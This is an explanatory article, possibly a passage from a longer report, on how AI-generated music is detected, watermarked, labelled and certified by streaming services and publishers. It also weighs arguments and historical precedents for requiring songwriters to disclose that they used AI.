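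Rigaud and colleagues then tried to identify which part of a track was generated. Splitting the track into vocals and backing and testing each one failed badly, because the separation software spread the traces of AI generation over both. When a real singer performed over AI backing, this method wrongly labelled the vocals as generated 95 percent of the time. A better method, which estimates how loud each part is from moment to moment, reduced that to 26 percent. That is still too unreliable for a record company to accuse a singer, and the researchers say artists need a way to appeal when a mistake could cost them money.

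Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues, from Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona and the music-monitoring company BMAT, asked how much of a track is AI. They define the AI share, α, as

α = energy of the AI parts / energy of all the parts,

where energy depends on how loud each part is. If the drums carry 30 percent of the energy and only the drums are generated, α is 0.3. From 240 songs they made 21,212 mixes, covering every combination of human and AI parts. They ran them through a detector that was 99.97 percent accurate on pure tracks and gave each one a score from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). The typical score stayed at 0.1 or below until AI supplied about half the energy, and approached 1 only when it supplied more than 90 percent. Drums and guitar were easier to detect than vocals, and the detector mostly missed the bass.

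When the researchers trained a network to estimate α directly, its estimates were off by only 0.076 on average. Such estimates could help a record company choose between the AI-Assisted and AI-Generated labels. But α measures sound energy, so a loud generated drum loop would count for more than a quiet but memorable generated riff.

Both teams imitated generated parts by passing human recordings through a decoder, so parts from Suno itself might give different results. The separation software Rigaud and colleagues used contains a similar decoder. It didn't seem to affect their tests, but it could in principle leave similar traces. A detector might then flag a song whose producer had used such software only to isolate a vocal.

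Liu and colleagues tested a case closer to that of "Hold On To You", whose writers uploaded a voice memo to Suno. They used an AI generator to remake human recordings, following suggestions based on professional musicians' comments. The best detector caught all of these remakes, while Deezer's published method missed 37 percent and Ircam's missed 40 percent. Even the best one could not detect that the songs had begun as human recordings.

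### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is an inaudible signal that the generator adds on purpose, so nobody has to guess which traces to look for. Suppose Suno hid a pattern of 32 ones and zeros (an invented length) in every recording. An unmarked track would have about a 1 in 4.3 billion (2³²) chance of matching it. With 95,000 human uploads a day, that would mean one false match about every 124 years. Real systems are less exact because they have to accept slightly damaged patterns, but they can still have far fewer false alarms than a detector.

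A fingerprint is a compact summary of a recording's sound, like the one Shazam uses to recognise a song, and adds nothing to the recording itself. If Suno kept a fingerprint of everything it generated, a streaming service could compare each upload with that database, which would grow by about 2.5 billion entries a year at the current rate.

In August 2026 Suno announced that it was introducing watermarks and fingerprints, along with download limits. TechRadar's *'Great music is made by people'* describes the aim as stopping people from flooding streaming services with AI music. These tools suit that purpose well because spammers typically upload thousands of unedited files from the generator.

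Watermarks work only for generators whose owners add them. A watermark from Suno can't reveal a song made with Treblo, and people can run some generators on their own computers without adding any mark. Laws in Europe and California that require marking should lead more companies to add it. Afchar and colleagues think watermarks could stop most ordinary users from passing off generated music as their own, but call the technique "far from flawless".

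A streaming service also has to look for the watermark and decide what it means. A song that Suno made from one line of text and a song that a professional uploaded to Suno with finished words and melody would both carry Suno's watermark. The watermark shows where the sound came from but not how much a person contributed to the composition.

### The leaked label report

On December 7, 2026, The Guardian reported on a leaked study by one of the three major record companies, which the newspaper didn't name. The study compared how Deezer, TIDAL, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube label AI music. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) reports that tracks with millions of plays had no AI label, and that the same release could have one on one service but not on another. The examples included songs by the AI acts Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue. The study rated Deezer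 the most consistent.

The Guardian sent the services examples of unlabelled tracks and artist pages. Houghton gives their replies:

| Service | Reply |
|---|---|
| Spotify | It labels AI Personas only if listeners might take them for humans, and doesn't promote AI-generated music in its playlists or algorithms |
| Apple Music | It is asking the record companies and distributors concerned to review the tracks and add tags |
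| YouTube | It updated the tracks in question |
| Deezer | Some tracks slip through when uploaders tamper with them, and a future update would probably catch these |
| TIDAL | No comment |

Spotify's answer doesn't cover every case, because some of the acts presented themselves as human and still had no badge when the story came out. Accounts of Apple's reply differ. Anadolu Ajansı, the Turkish news agency, reports that neither Apple nor TIDAL made a statement on whether it would label AI content.

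Neither account includes how many tracks the record company checked or how it established that they were AI-generated, so the study can't show what share of AI music goes unlabelled or contradict Deezer's accuracy claim. If Deezer misses 2 in 1,000 of the 90,000 AI tracks it now receives each day, about 66,000 a year will have no label. Those tracks stay in its recommendations, so they have a better chance of becoming popular than the ones it catches. Even if the 99.8 percent figure is right, a few missed tracks are likely to become well known.

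The findings are more damaging for Spotify and Apple Music, which rely mainly on uploaders to declare AI. The record company found these AI acts without the services' help. The acts had large audiences and were less subtle cases than a human song with a generated bass line. Ed Newton-Rex, a copyright campaigner and former technology executive, told The Guardian that the platforms' approach was "very permissive".

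TIDAL had already decided to start removing fully generated songs on December 9, after finding that more than 43 percent of its uploads over three months were AI-generated. The tracks it catches will no longer need labels, but false alarms become more serious, because a human artist's song would be removed from the service and not just from its recommendations.

### Songs with nothing to find

Detectors and watermarks depend on generated sound, so they would have missed the Suno demo behind "Say La V". They also miss a melody that Suno wrote if a person sings it. Even much better detectors would miss a lot of the use that Rolling Stone's and Harding's sources described.

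Lyrics can also contain some evidence of AI use. Rigaud and colleagues do not study human recordings of generated lyrics, but they mention detectors that look for patterns typical of AI-written text. These are harder to fool by changing the sound, but they perform less well. They would presumably be even less reliable if a songwriter rewrote half the lines.

Melody and harmony provide even less evidence of AI use. Liu and colleagues found generated rock songs with chord changes that don't fit the style, as well as piano passages with more than ten notes at once. A band would have to remove the extra notes to play the song. The chord changes might remain, but they wouldn't prove that a generator was used, because plenty of human songwriters like unexpected chords. STIM, the Swedish royalty society, told Reuters that detection tools alone can't settle questions about composition and copyright,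 as The Star reported.

Software that recognises cover versions might get a little further. Companies like Audible Magic already match songs across different recordings, so Suno could in theory compare new releases with the melodies it has generated. But "Hold On To You" would also match, even though its writers composed the tune before uploading it. Only Suno's records of what each user put in could show whether a tune came from the user or from Suno, and Suno has little reason to expose its paying customers. With billions of songs in the database, many matches would also be coincidences.

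### Session files and signed statements

If the audio is inconclusive, a publisher or record company can ask the songwriters for evidence of how they made the song. A session file is the project that recording software saves, with the separate takes, edits and settings. It is better evidence than the stems that Fenix Flexin posted. A real session usually contains mistakes and abandoned ideas. Somebody could fake those, but faking them for every song would use up much of the time that AI saves.

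Session files are good evidence of who performed a part but much weaker evidence of who thought of it. A songwriter can listen to a melody from Suno, hum it into her phone and start a genuine session from the voice memo. A program can also store a digitally signed record of its actions in a file's metadata, and the signature shows whether anyone has changed the record. But a person can re-record the music or export it without the metadata, so a missing record doesn't show that the music was made without AI.

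A signed statement can deter lying by raising the penalty, though it can't reveal a lie. In the earlier example, a songwriter lost 10 by disclosing and 40 if exposed, so she was better off staying silent as long as the chance of exposure was below 25 percent. If her publisher made her sign a statement about AI, and she lost another 60 for breaking it, that threshold would fall to 10 percent (10 / 100). That might persuade her to disclose a generated vocal that any detector could examine. But if she had a melody from Suno and only a 1 percent chance of exposure, her total loss from exposure would have to exceed 1,000 before she was better off disclosing it.

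Publishers could raise the chance of exposure with random checks. If a publisher asked for the session files and Suno account history behind one song in 20, and the checks always detected hidden AI use, the chance would be at least 5 percent and a cost of 200 would be enough. But the checks would miss some cases, because a songwriter could use an account in someone else's name. They would also take up honest writers' time and require them to show unfinished work to a company they may later negotiate with.

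The statement, like a contract clause, has to name generated words, melodies and performances. If it only mentions "using AI", someone who sang a chorus she got from Suno may convince herself she has nothing to declare.

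## Should songwriters have to say that they used AI?

A disclosure rule may still be worth having, even if nobody can fully enforce it, if songwriters owe someone the truth about their use of AI. Co-writers and publishers have the strongest claim to know, because they share or buy rights that may not exist. The public also has a good claim when a generated voice sings on the record, but its claim is weak if a generator only made the demo. Both sides tend to argue about "AI music" in general, so they often have different songs in mind.

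### What listeners and rival writers are owed

Jennie Hayes Kurtz, half of the Americana duo Brother and the Hayes, compares songs to groceries. In Nashville Scene, she argues that consumers have "a right to know" what they are getting and can then decide for themselves. Saving Country Music's *AI Song Tops Billboard Chart* makes the same comparison and calls for disclosure whenever AI made any part of the music. INTA's *Standing Up for Humans in the Music Industry* (2025) cites a British poll in which 83 percent said AI-generated songs must carry a clear label.

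In response to readers' comments, however, the writer at Saving Country Music narrowed the demand for disclosure considerably, to songs in which AI did most of the writing or music. The writer thought some AI assistance might be fine, and that in an ideal world AI could build a scratch track (a rough backing) for a songwriter who would otherwise need a band. So one of the loudest advocates of disclosure would probably not require it for a Nashville demo.

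The best reply to Kurtz is that people don't have to supply information just because others want it. Fans might also like to know how many takes a vocal needed. A duty to disclose seems to require something more, such as that listeners would otherwise believe something false. A generated lead vocal meets that condition, since most people assume that somebody is singing. When a band re-records a song that a person wrote, listeners' beliefs about the record are true. A melody from Suno is in between, because the writing credit misleads anyone who reads it, but few people do.

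Writers who avoid AI also complain of unfair competition. Saving Country Music asks why a song that Suno made in seconds should compete on a chart with one that half a dozen people spent hours or days on. But a generated song is cheap whether or not its writer discloses the use of AI. Maggie Reaves, who told a reporter about her Suno demos, paid about 48 cents for each. Disclosure helps her rivals only if buyers then prefer human work. It matters most when people are judging or paying for human authorship, as in a songwriting award.

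Herstand therefore wants more than labels, and his main demand is that wholly generated songs stop earning royalties. He doesn't object to an AI singer on a demo that is never released, although he'd rather the producer found a human singer and offered them a share of the royalties. An older dispute over automated music also ended with a rule about royalties. According to Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming*, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1908 that player-piano rolls weren't copies under copyright law, and Congress made their manufacturers pay royalties the following year.

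### Data and trust

In a newsletter quoted in AppleInsider's *AI content in Apple Music can now be labeled*, Apple calls tagging AI content the first step towards giving the industry the data it needs for "thoughtful policies around AI". This argument for disclosure doesn't depend on what listeners want.

Voluntary declarations could produce misleading data, however. Suppose AI plays a part in 40 percent of releases, and a quarter of the people responsible declare it. Only 10 percent of releases would be tagged. If half of them declared it the next year, that figure would rise to 20 percent, and AI use would seem to have doubled even though it hadn't changed. Policymakers could also collect data without a public label. BMI, which already accepts partly generated songs, could ask its members in confidence.

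The trust argument for disclosure is that people forgive an admission of AI use more easily than a discovery, as Schilke and Reimann found in their experiments. Tyga's *$tarface* doesn't test this cleanly. In Interlochen Public Radio's *Tyga and A.I. in music* (2026), Pitchfork's news director, Alex Suskind, recalls that Tyga firmly denied using AI before confirming it to Vibe. If Suskind is right, Tyga was less candid early on than he seemed.

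Pitchfork gave the album 0.0, a score it had last given to a new album by a single artist in 2006. Suskind, who doesn't work on reviews, described the score as partly a statement about what the album represents. He also said the music reminded him of a bad video game, so it's impossible to tell how much the use of AI, the denial of it and the songs themselves each lowered the score.

The trust argument gives songwriters little practical reason to disclose their use of AI if they are unlikely to be found out, but it is stronger as a moral argument among colleagues. A co-writer who agreed to an equal split because she thought her partner had composed the tune has a grievance even if she never learns that AI generated it.

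### Tools, tricks and thresholds

Tyga defends himself by arguing that musicians have never listed their tools. In REAL 103.9's *Tyga Says He Used AI To Make New Album* (2026), he calls AI "no different than when Auto-Tune came out", and says that real artists took that tool and used it. The producer Flying Lotus also thinks the backlash resembles old complaints about Auto-Tune, drum machines and laptops, according to MusicRadar's *Flying Lotus on early musical adventures, AI and more*.

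But credits name people by role, and a generator can fill one of those roles. If a guitarist had played the solos that Tyga generated, it would be normal to credit the guitarist. Herstand goes further and says that an accountant with a Suno subscription isn't comparable to Prince with a drum machine. He's right about the accountant, but his comparison doesn't fit a songwriter who brings a finished song to Suno.

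Suskind finds it fairly defensible to want to keep methods private, but he thinks Tyga used the magician defence to excuse music he hadn't put much effort into. Tyga's listeners, unlike a magician's audience, didn't know there was a trick. A credit also needn't give away much. "Guitar: AI" doesn't reveal the prompt, just as a guitarist's name doesn't reveal the amplifier settings.

The threshold objection is harder to answer. Lili McGrady, who co-founded the certification company Humanable, told INTA that if a songwriter admits that AI wrote 2 percent of a song, somebody who doesn't want to pay royalties could say it was 100 percent and demand proof. *Songwriting 2.0* asks the Copyright Office and the collecting societies to clarify what "partially AI-generated" means.

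One solution is to ask what the AI did instead of how much. Venable divides AI tools into five kinds:

- Assistive tools support a human process, such as editing or mixing.
- Generative tools create new musical material, from a drum fill to a complete track.
- Substitution tools replace something people used to buy, such as background music.
- Simulation tools imitate an identifiable voice, style or performer.
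- Infrastructure tools detect, label, license or pay for music.

Venable acknowledges that the categories overlap. If a Nashville writer making a demo uploads a voice memo and gets back a full arrangement in a copy of Jelly Roll's voice, the software has assisted a human song, generated new parts, replaced a track guy and simulated a star. Still, a publisher would learn far more from that description than from "30 percent AI". A threshold can also be useful even if it is arbitrary in borderline cases. Even without an exact definition of "material", a complete melody clearly qualifies and one changed word doesn't.

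Labels may also make good work seem worse, as an "AI" label did in Wu and Holmes's (2026) experiment even when a person had composed the piece. In Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*, the researchers warn that even truthful attribution can have "real consequences" for how people hear music. But according to PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias*, Chia and colleagues found no such general effect for pop, even though they credited some songs to invented composers with names like "TuneSoft".

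Supporters of disclosure can reply that if an AI label changes how people hear a song, the song's origin matters to them. But when people find a human-made piece duller because it is labelled as AI, their reaction looks more like prejudice than an informed preference. The risk of such prejudice is greatest when the label doesn't distinguish partial from full use of AI.

The most damaging objection is that requiring disclosure punishes honest people and rewards liars. A lyricist who had used AI told other readers of Saving Country Music that people should always disclose it, "but they won't".

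Herstand wants people to have to submit proof when they upload a song, such as stems, a screen recording of the session, or a video of the singer. Fenix Flexin's stems showed that some of this evidence proves little. Checks can also go wrong for honest artists. Herstand cites Andriana-Yaroslava Saienko, a Ukrainian artist whose music the distributor TuneCore blocked because it believed she had used improperly licensed AI tools, which she denies. Checks can reduce the advantage of lying about a recording, but they do little to prevent lies about who wrote a melody.

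### How earlier secrets came out

Musicians kept secrets about their work long before AI music generators such as Suno existed. Disclosure tended to become normal when the secret involved a person who could demand money or credit, which a generator can't do.

Hip-hop producers in the 1980s often sampled other people's records without permission. In 1991 a federal judge in New York blocked sales of a Biz Markie song that sampled Gilbert O'Sullivan, and record companies then became much stricter about having producers declare and license their samples. This is the strongest precedent for compulsory disclosure to a business partner, but it depends on an owner who can recognise the record and sue. A generated sample usually has no such owner. The Los Angeles producer Yannick "Thurz" Koffi voluntarily told Scientific American that he and his collaborators use Suno snippets in the styles of different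 eras instead of samples.

**Ghostwriting.** Lead composers for film and television have often left out the names of people who wrote some of their music, and a norm of disclosure is only now forming. Complete Music Update's *Ivors Academy launches campaign to 'End Ghostwriting'* (2025) reports that the academy, the British association for songwriters and composers, wants lead composers to credit everyone who wrote a cue from scratch or made a "significant new creative contribution". That would be a sensible threshold for AI too. But the campaign exists because hidden composers lose royalties and future work, which isn't a reason to credit an AI generator such as Suno. Ben Camp of Berklee College of Music draws the opposite lesson from ghostwriting in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here*, calling AI the newest tool in a long tradition of "ghost artists".

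**Uncredited session players.** Roger McGuinn was the only member of the Byrds who played an instrument on "Mr. Tambourine Man"; studio musicians played the rest. Albums later came to name such players, but only by custom and with many exceptions. In a more blatant case, Martha Wash sang on two Black Box hits that Katrin Quinol lip-synced on stage (Los Angeles Times, 1990). There seems to be no US law requiring vocal credits, despite a popular story that the case led to one. Wash could perform the songs herself, and in 1990 she was about to. A voice invented by Suno has no real singer behind it who could do the same, and the session singer who wasn't hired has no performance to claim.

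Rob Pilatus and Fab Morvan of Milli Vanilli hadn't sung on their album, which sold an estimated 7 million copies. A settlement let buyers claim $1 for a single, $2 for an album or cassette and $3 for a CD, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Approves Milli Vanilli Settlement*. The judge had rejected an earlier offer that required fans to buy more products to get their refund. The companies that settled also paid a California county $100,000 to resolve false advertising charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1991). The duo lost their Grammy, which voters had awarded based on credits that record companies supplied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Milli Vanilli to Forfeit Best New Artist Grammy*.

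The scandal strengthened the norm against false credits but didn't create a duty to reveal every hidden contributor. It is a good precedent for judging a record company that credits a person with a generated vocal, but a poor one for judging a songwriter who doesn't mention that she used AI on her demo, because she has told buyers nothing false.

Mark Taylor, who co-produced Cher's "Believe", made its famous vocal effect with Auto-Tune but told Sound on Sound in 1999 that he had used a Digitech Talker. MusicRadar reports that he was trying to hide his method. The University of Richmond's *A Brief History of Auto-Tune*, a page from a student course, says that many producers kept the software secret because they feared it would look like cheating. Disclosing Auto-Tune never became the norm, but as people got used to the sound, producers no longer had a reason to hide it.

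Auto-Tune, Tyga's favourite precedent, is therefore a good guide to how the secrecy might end, but it doesn't show that artists were open about the tool from the start. Auto-Tune also replaced far less human work than AI generators do. It cut the time spent correcting pitch from about two weeks to half a day, according to an estimate on the same page, but a singer still had to perform the song.

Queen had nothing to hide when it volunteered on its album sleeves that it had used no synthesizers. When the band did use one, on *The Game* in 1980, it disclosed that too. Other bands didn't have to do the same. A synthesizer was also bulky, and everyone in the studio could see it, whereas a songwriter can use Suno on her phone on the way to the session.

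**The Parental Advisory label.** Under political pressure, American record companies agreed in 1985 to label albums with explicit content, which parents couldn't detect from the cover. The label became standard although no law required it. The record industry's AI icons would work similarly, but anyone can check lyrics by listening, and the sticker described what was on the record, not who made it. The voluntary label still put pressure on artists. Walmart refused to stock albums that carried it, so record companies made clean versions. An AI label that keeps a song off a chart could create similar pressure, and the easiest response would be to leave the label off.

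### Which kind of disclosure answers which objection

The proposals differ mainly in who gets the information:

| Design | Objections it meets | Objections it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Telling business partners only | Methods stay private, and the public can't attach a stigma | Listeners learn nothing, and liars still gain |
| Detailed credits | One label is too crude, and nobody should have to list every tool | Liars still gain, and shared roles need a threshold |
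| Two-level badge | Listeners may miss information buried in the credits | Stigma, arbitrary thresholds and the advantage of lying |
| Human-made certification | AI users don't have to confess or explain their methods | Human writers do the paperwork, and liars can sign it |

Disclosure to partners already exists on a small scale. SongU.com, an online songwriting school, lets its members pitch songs to publishers and song pluggers, who try to get them recorded. Light, in *Navigating AI in Songwriting*, tells members to explain exactly how they used AI unless the listing bans it altogether. One of her model notes says that the writers made the lyrics and melody but AI created the track. Another admits that all the music is generated. (Light practises what she preaches. She tells readers that AI summarised the 65 pages of emails behind her article.)

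These notes separate the song from the demo, so a publisher can tell which rights it might be buying. Some of SongU's publishers accept AI demos and others refuse them, so a writer who discloses one can still lose the pitch. The notes are also only as accurate as the writer's knowledge. One reader told Light that AI "changes my melody slightly at times", so a demo of a song written entirely by a person can contain a few AI-generated melody notes that nobody meant to use.

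Partners such as publishers may not always want to know whether a songwriter used AI, either. *Songwriting 2.0* asks whether publishers should discourage AI or encourage it to reduce the number of songwriters on each song. A publisher that gains from smaller writing teams has little reason to disclose the AI use to anyone else.

Detailed credits go further, because the public can see them. Spotify supports them because it considers AI use "a spectrum, not a binary". Venable adds that a disclosure made when the music is created should accompany it to labels, streaming services and royalty societies, so that nobody has to enter or interpret it again. This would help with songs by outside writers, because the record company may know nothing about the writing session. But it would also make a private note to a publisher public, so some writers would stop disclosing their AI use to publishers.

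The record industry's two-level badge is easier to notice and more likely to stigmatise. IFPI quotes an adviser to one of the badge's backers, the Human Artistry Campaign, who says that "honesty has always been the best policy", but the badge does not require songwriters to disclose AI use in songwriting. Spotify's AI Persona badge avoids the problem of judging how much AI was used because it covers only whether the artist exists. Spotify thinks it can determine this, according to Michigan Public. The badge appears on artist profiles, so it does not cover songwriters who work behind the scenes and have no profile.

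### Certifying the human songs instead

Humanable lets people declare that they didn't use generative AI. McGrady and Tim Wipperman launched the company in Nashville in September 2024. After it checks their identity, members sign an affidavit for each song, stating that the song was created without generative AI and that, as far as they know, any co-writers didn't use it either. Kill the DJ's *Musicians register with Humanable to keep AI from taking their streams* adds that members sign under penalty of perjury. They can then display Humanable's trademark, which McGrady compares to an organic label.

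With this approach, AI users don't have to disclose anything, and nobody has to work out what percentage of a song is AI-generated, because any use of generative AI disqualifies it. But some cases are still doubtful. McGrady says the company certifies that people wrote, sang and played the song. "Say La V" would seem to pass that test, but its writers used Suno for the demo, so they might hesitate to sign a statement that they created it "without generative AI".

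The certificate is also much easier to get than an organic one. Inspectors visit organic farms, while Humanable usually certifies a song instantly. By the end of April 2025, about eight months after its launch, it had certified more than 5 million songs with two full-time employees, or over 20,000 songs a day. Many presumably came in bulk from publishers' catalogues, and songs from before AI music generators existed hardly need investigating. McGrady says there is an auditing system, but at that rate it can examine only a tiny sample of new songs. The wording about co-writers leaves another gap, because if a writer hides from her partners that a melody came from Suno, they can still sign in good faith.

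Jeffrey Anthony, a former session drummer, wants stricter checks. In *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox*, he argues that if one distributor rejects a false claim, the artist can move to another. His Musical Form Institute offers a Certificate of Embodied Production for recordings made without generative AI, pitch correction or software that moves notes onto a grid, though he accepts AI-assisted mastering. A trained analyst reviews every recording, and the scheme has a public registry and an appeals process. The certificate would exclude much modern pop that contains no AI-generated music, and it relies on the musicians' word for anything that can't be determined from the audio.

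Another mark is Played By Humans, a free certificate for musicians that Moraes announces in *The Ghost in the Machine*. The composer Lera Auerbach's declaration, *Made by Humans*, allows tools that carry out human intentions but not systems that originate or compose. If each mark has its own definition, listeners will have to learn what each one means, which is also the problem with AI labels.

In MusicRow's *Humanable Partners With Symphonic Distribution To Identify AI-Free Music* (2025), the distributor Symphonic calls for streaming services to adopt a standard like Humanable's AI-free certification. The announcement also says certification will ensure full copyright protection and royalties. A private certificate can't ensure either, though it might help a songwriter if someone disputes their authorship. Hahnen's *Humanable Expands AI-Free Certification Process* (2026) reports that the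 company has since extended certification to podcasts, audiobooks, films and photography.

McGrady also wants streaming services to add a switch that lets listeners filter for certified music. That would give the certificate some commercial value, but it would also make a false affidavit more profitable. Songwriters who never used AI would have to register every song to stay visible to listeners who turned the filter on. Kurtz, who uses Humanable, says people often ask her why the burden falls on human artists. She would prefer a law that charged people who publish AI products an extra $5 for a label, though someone would still have to identify those products.
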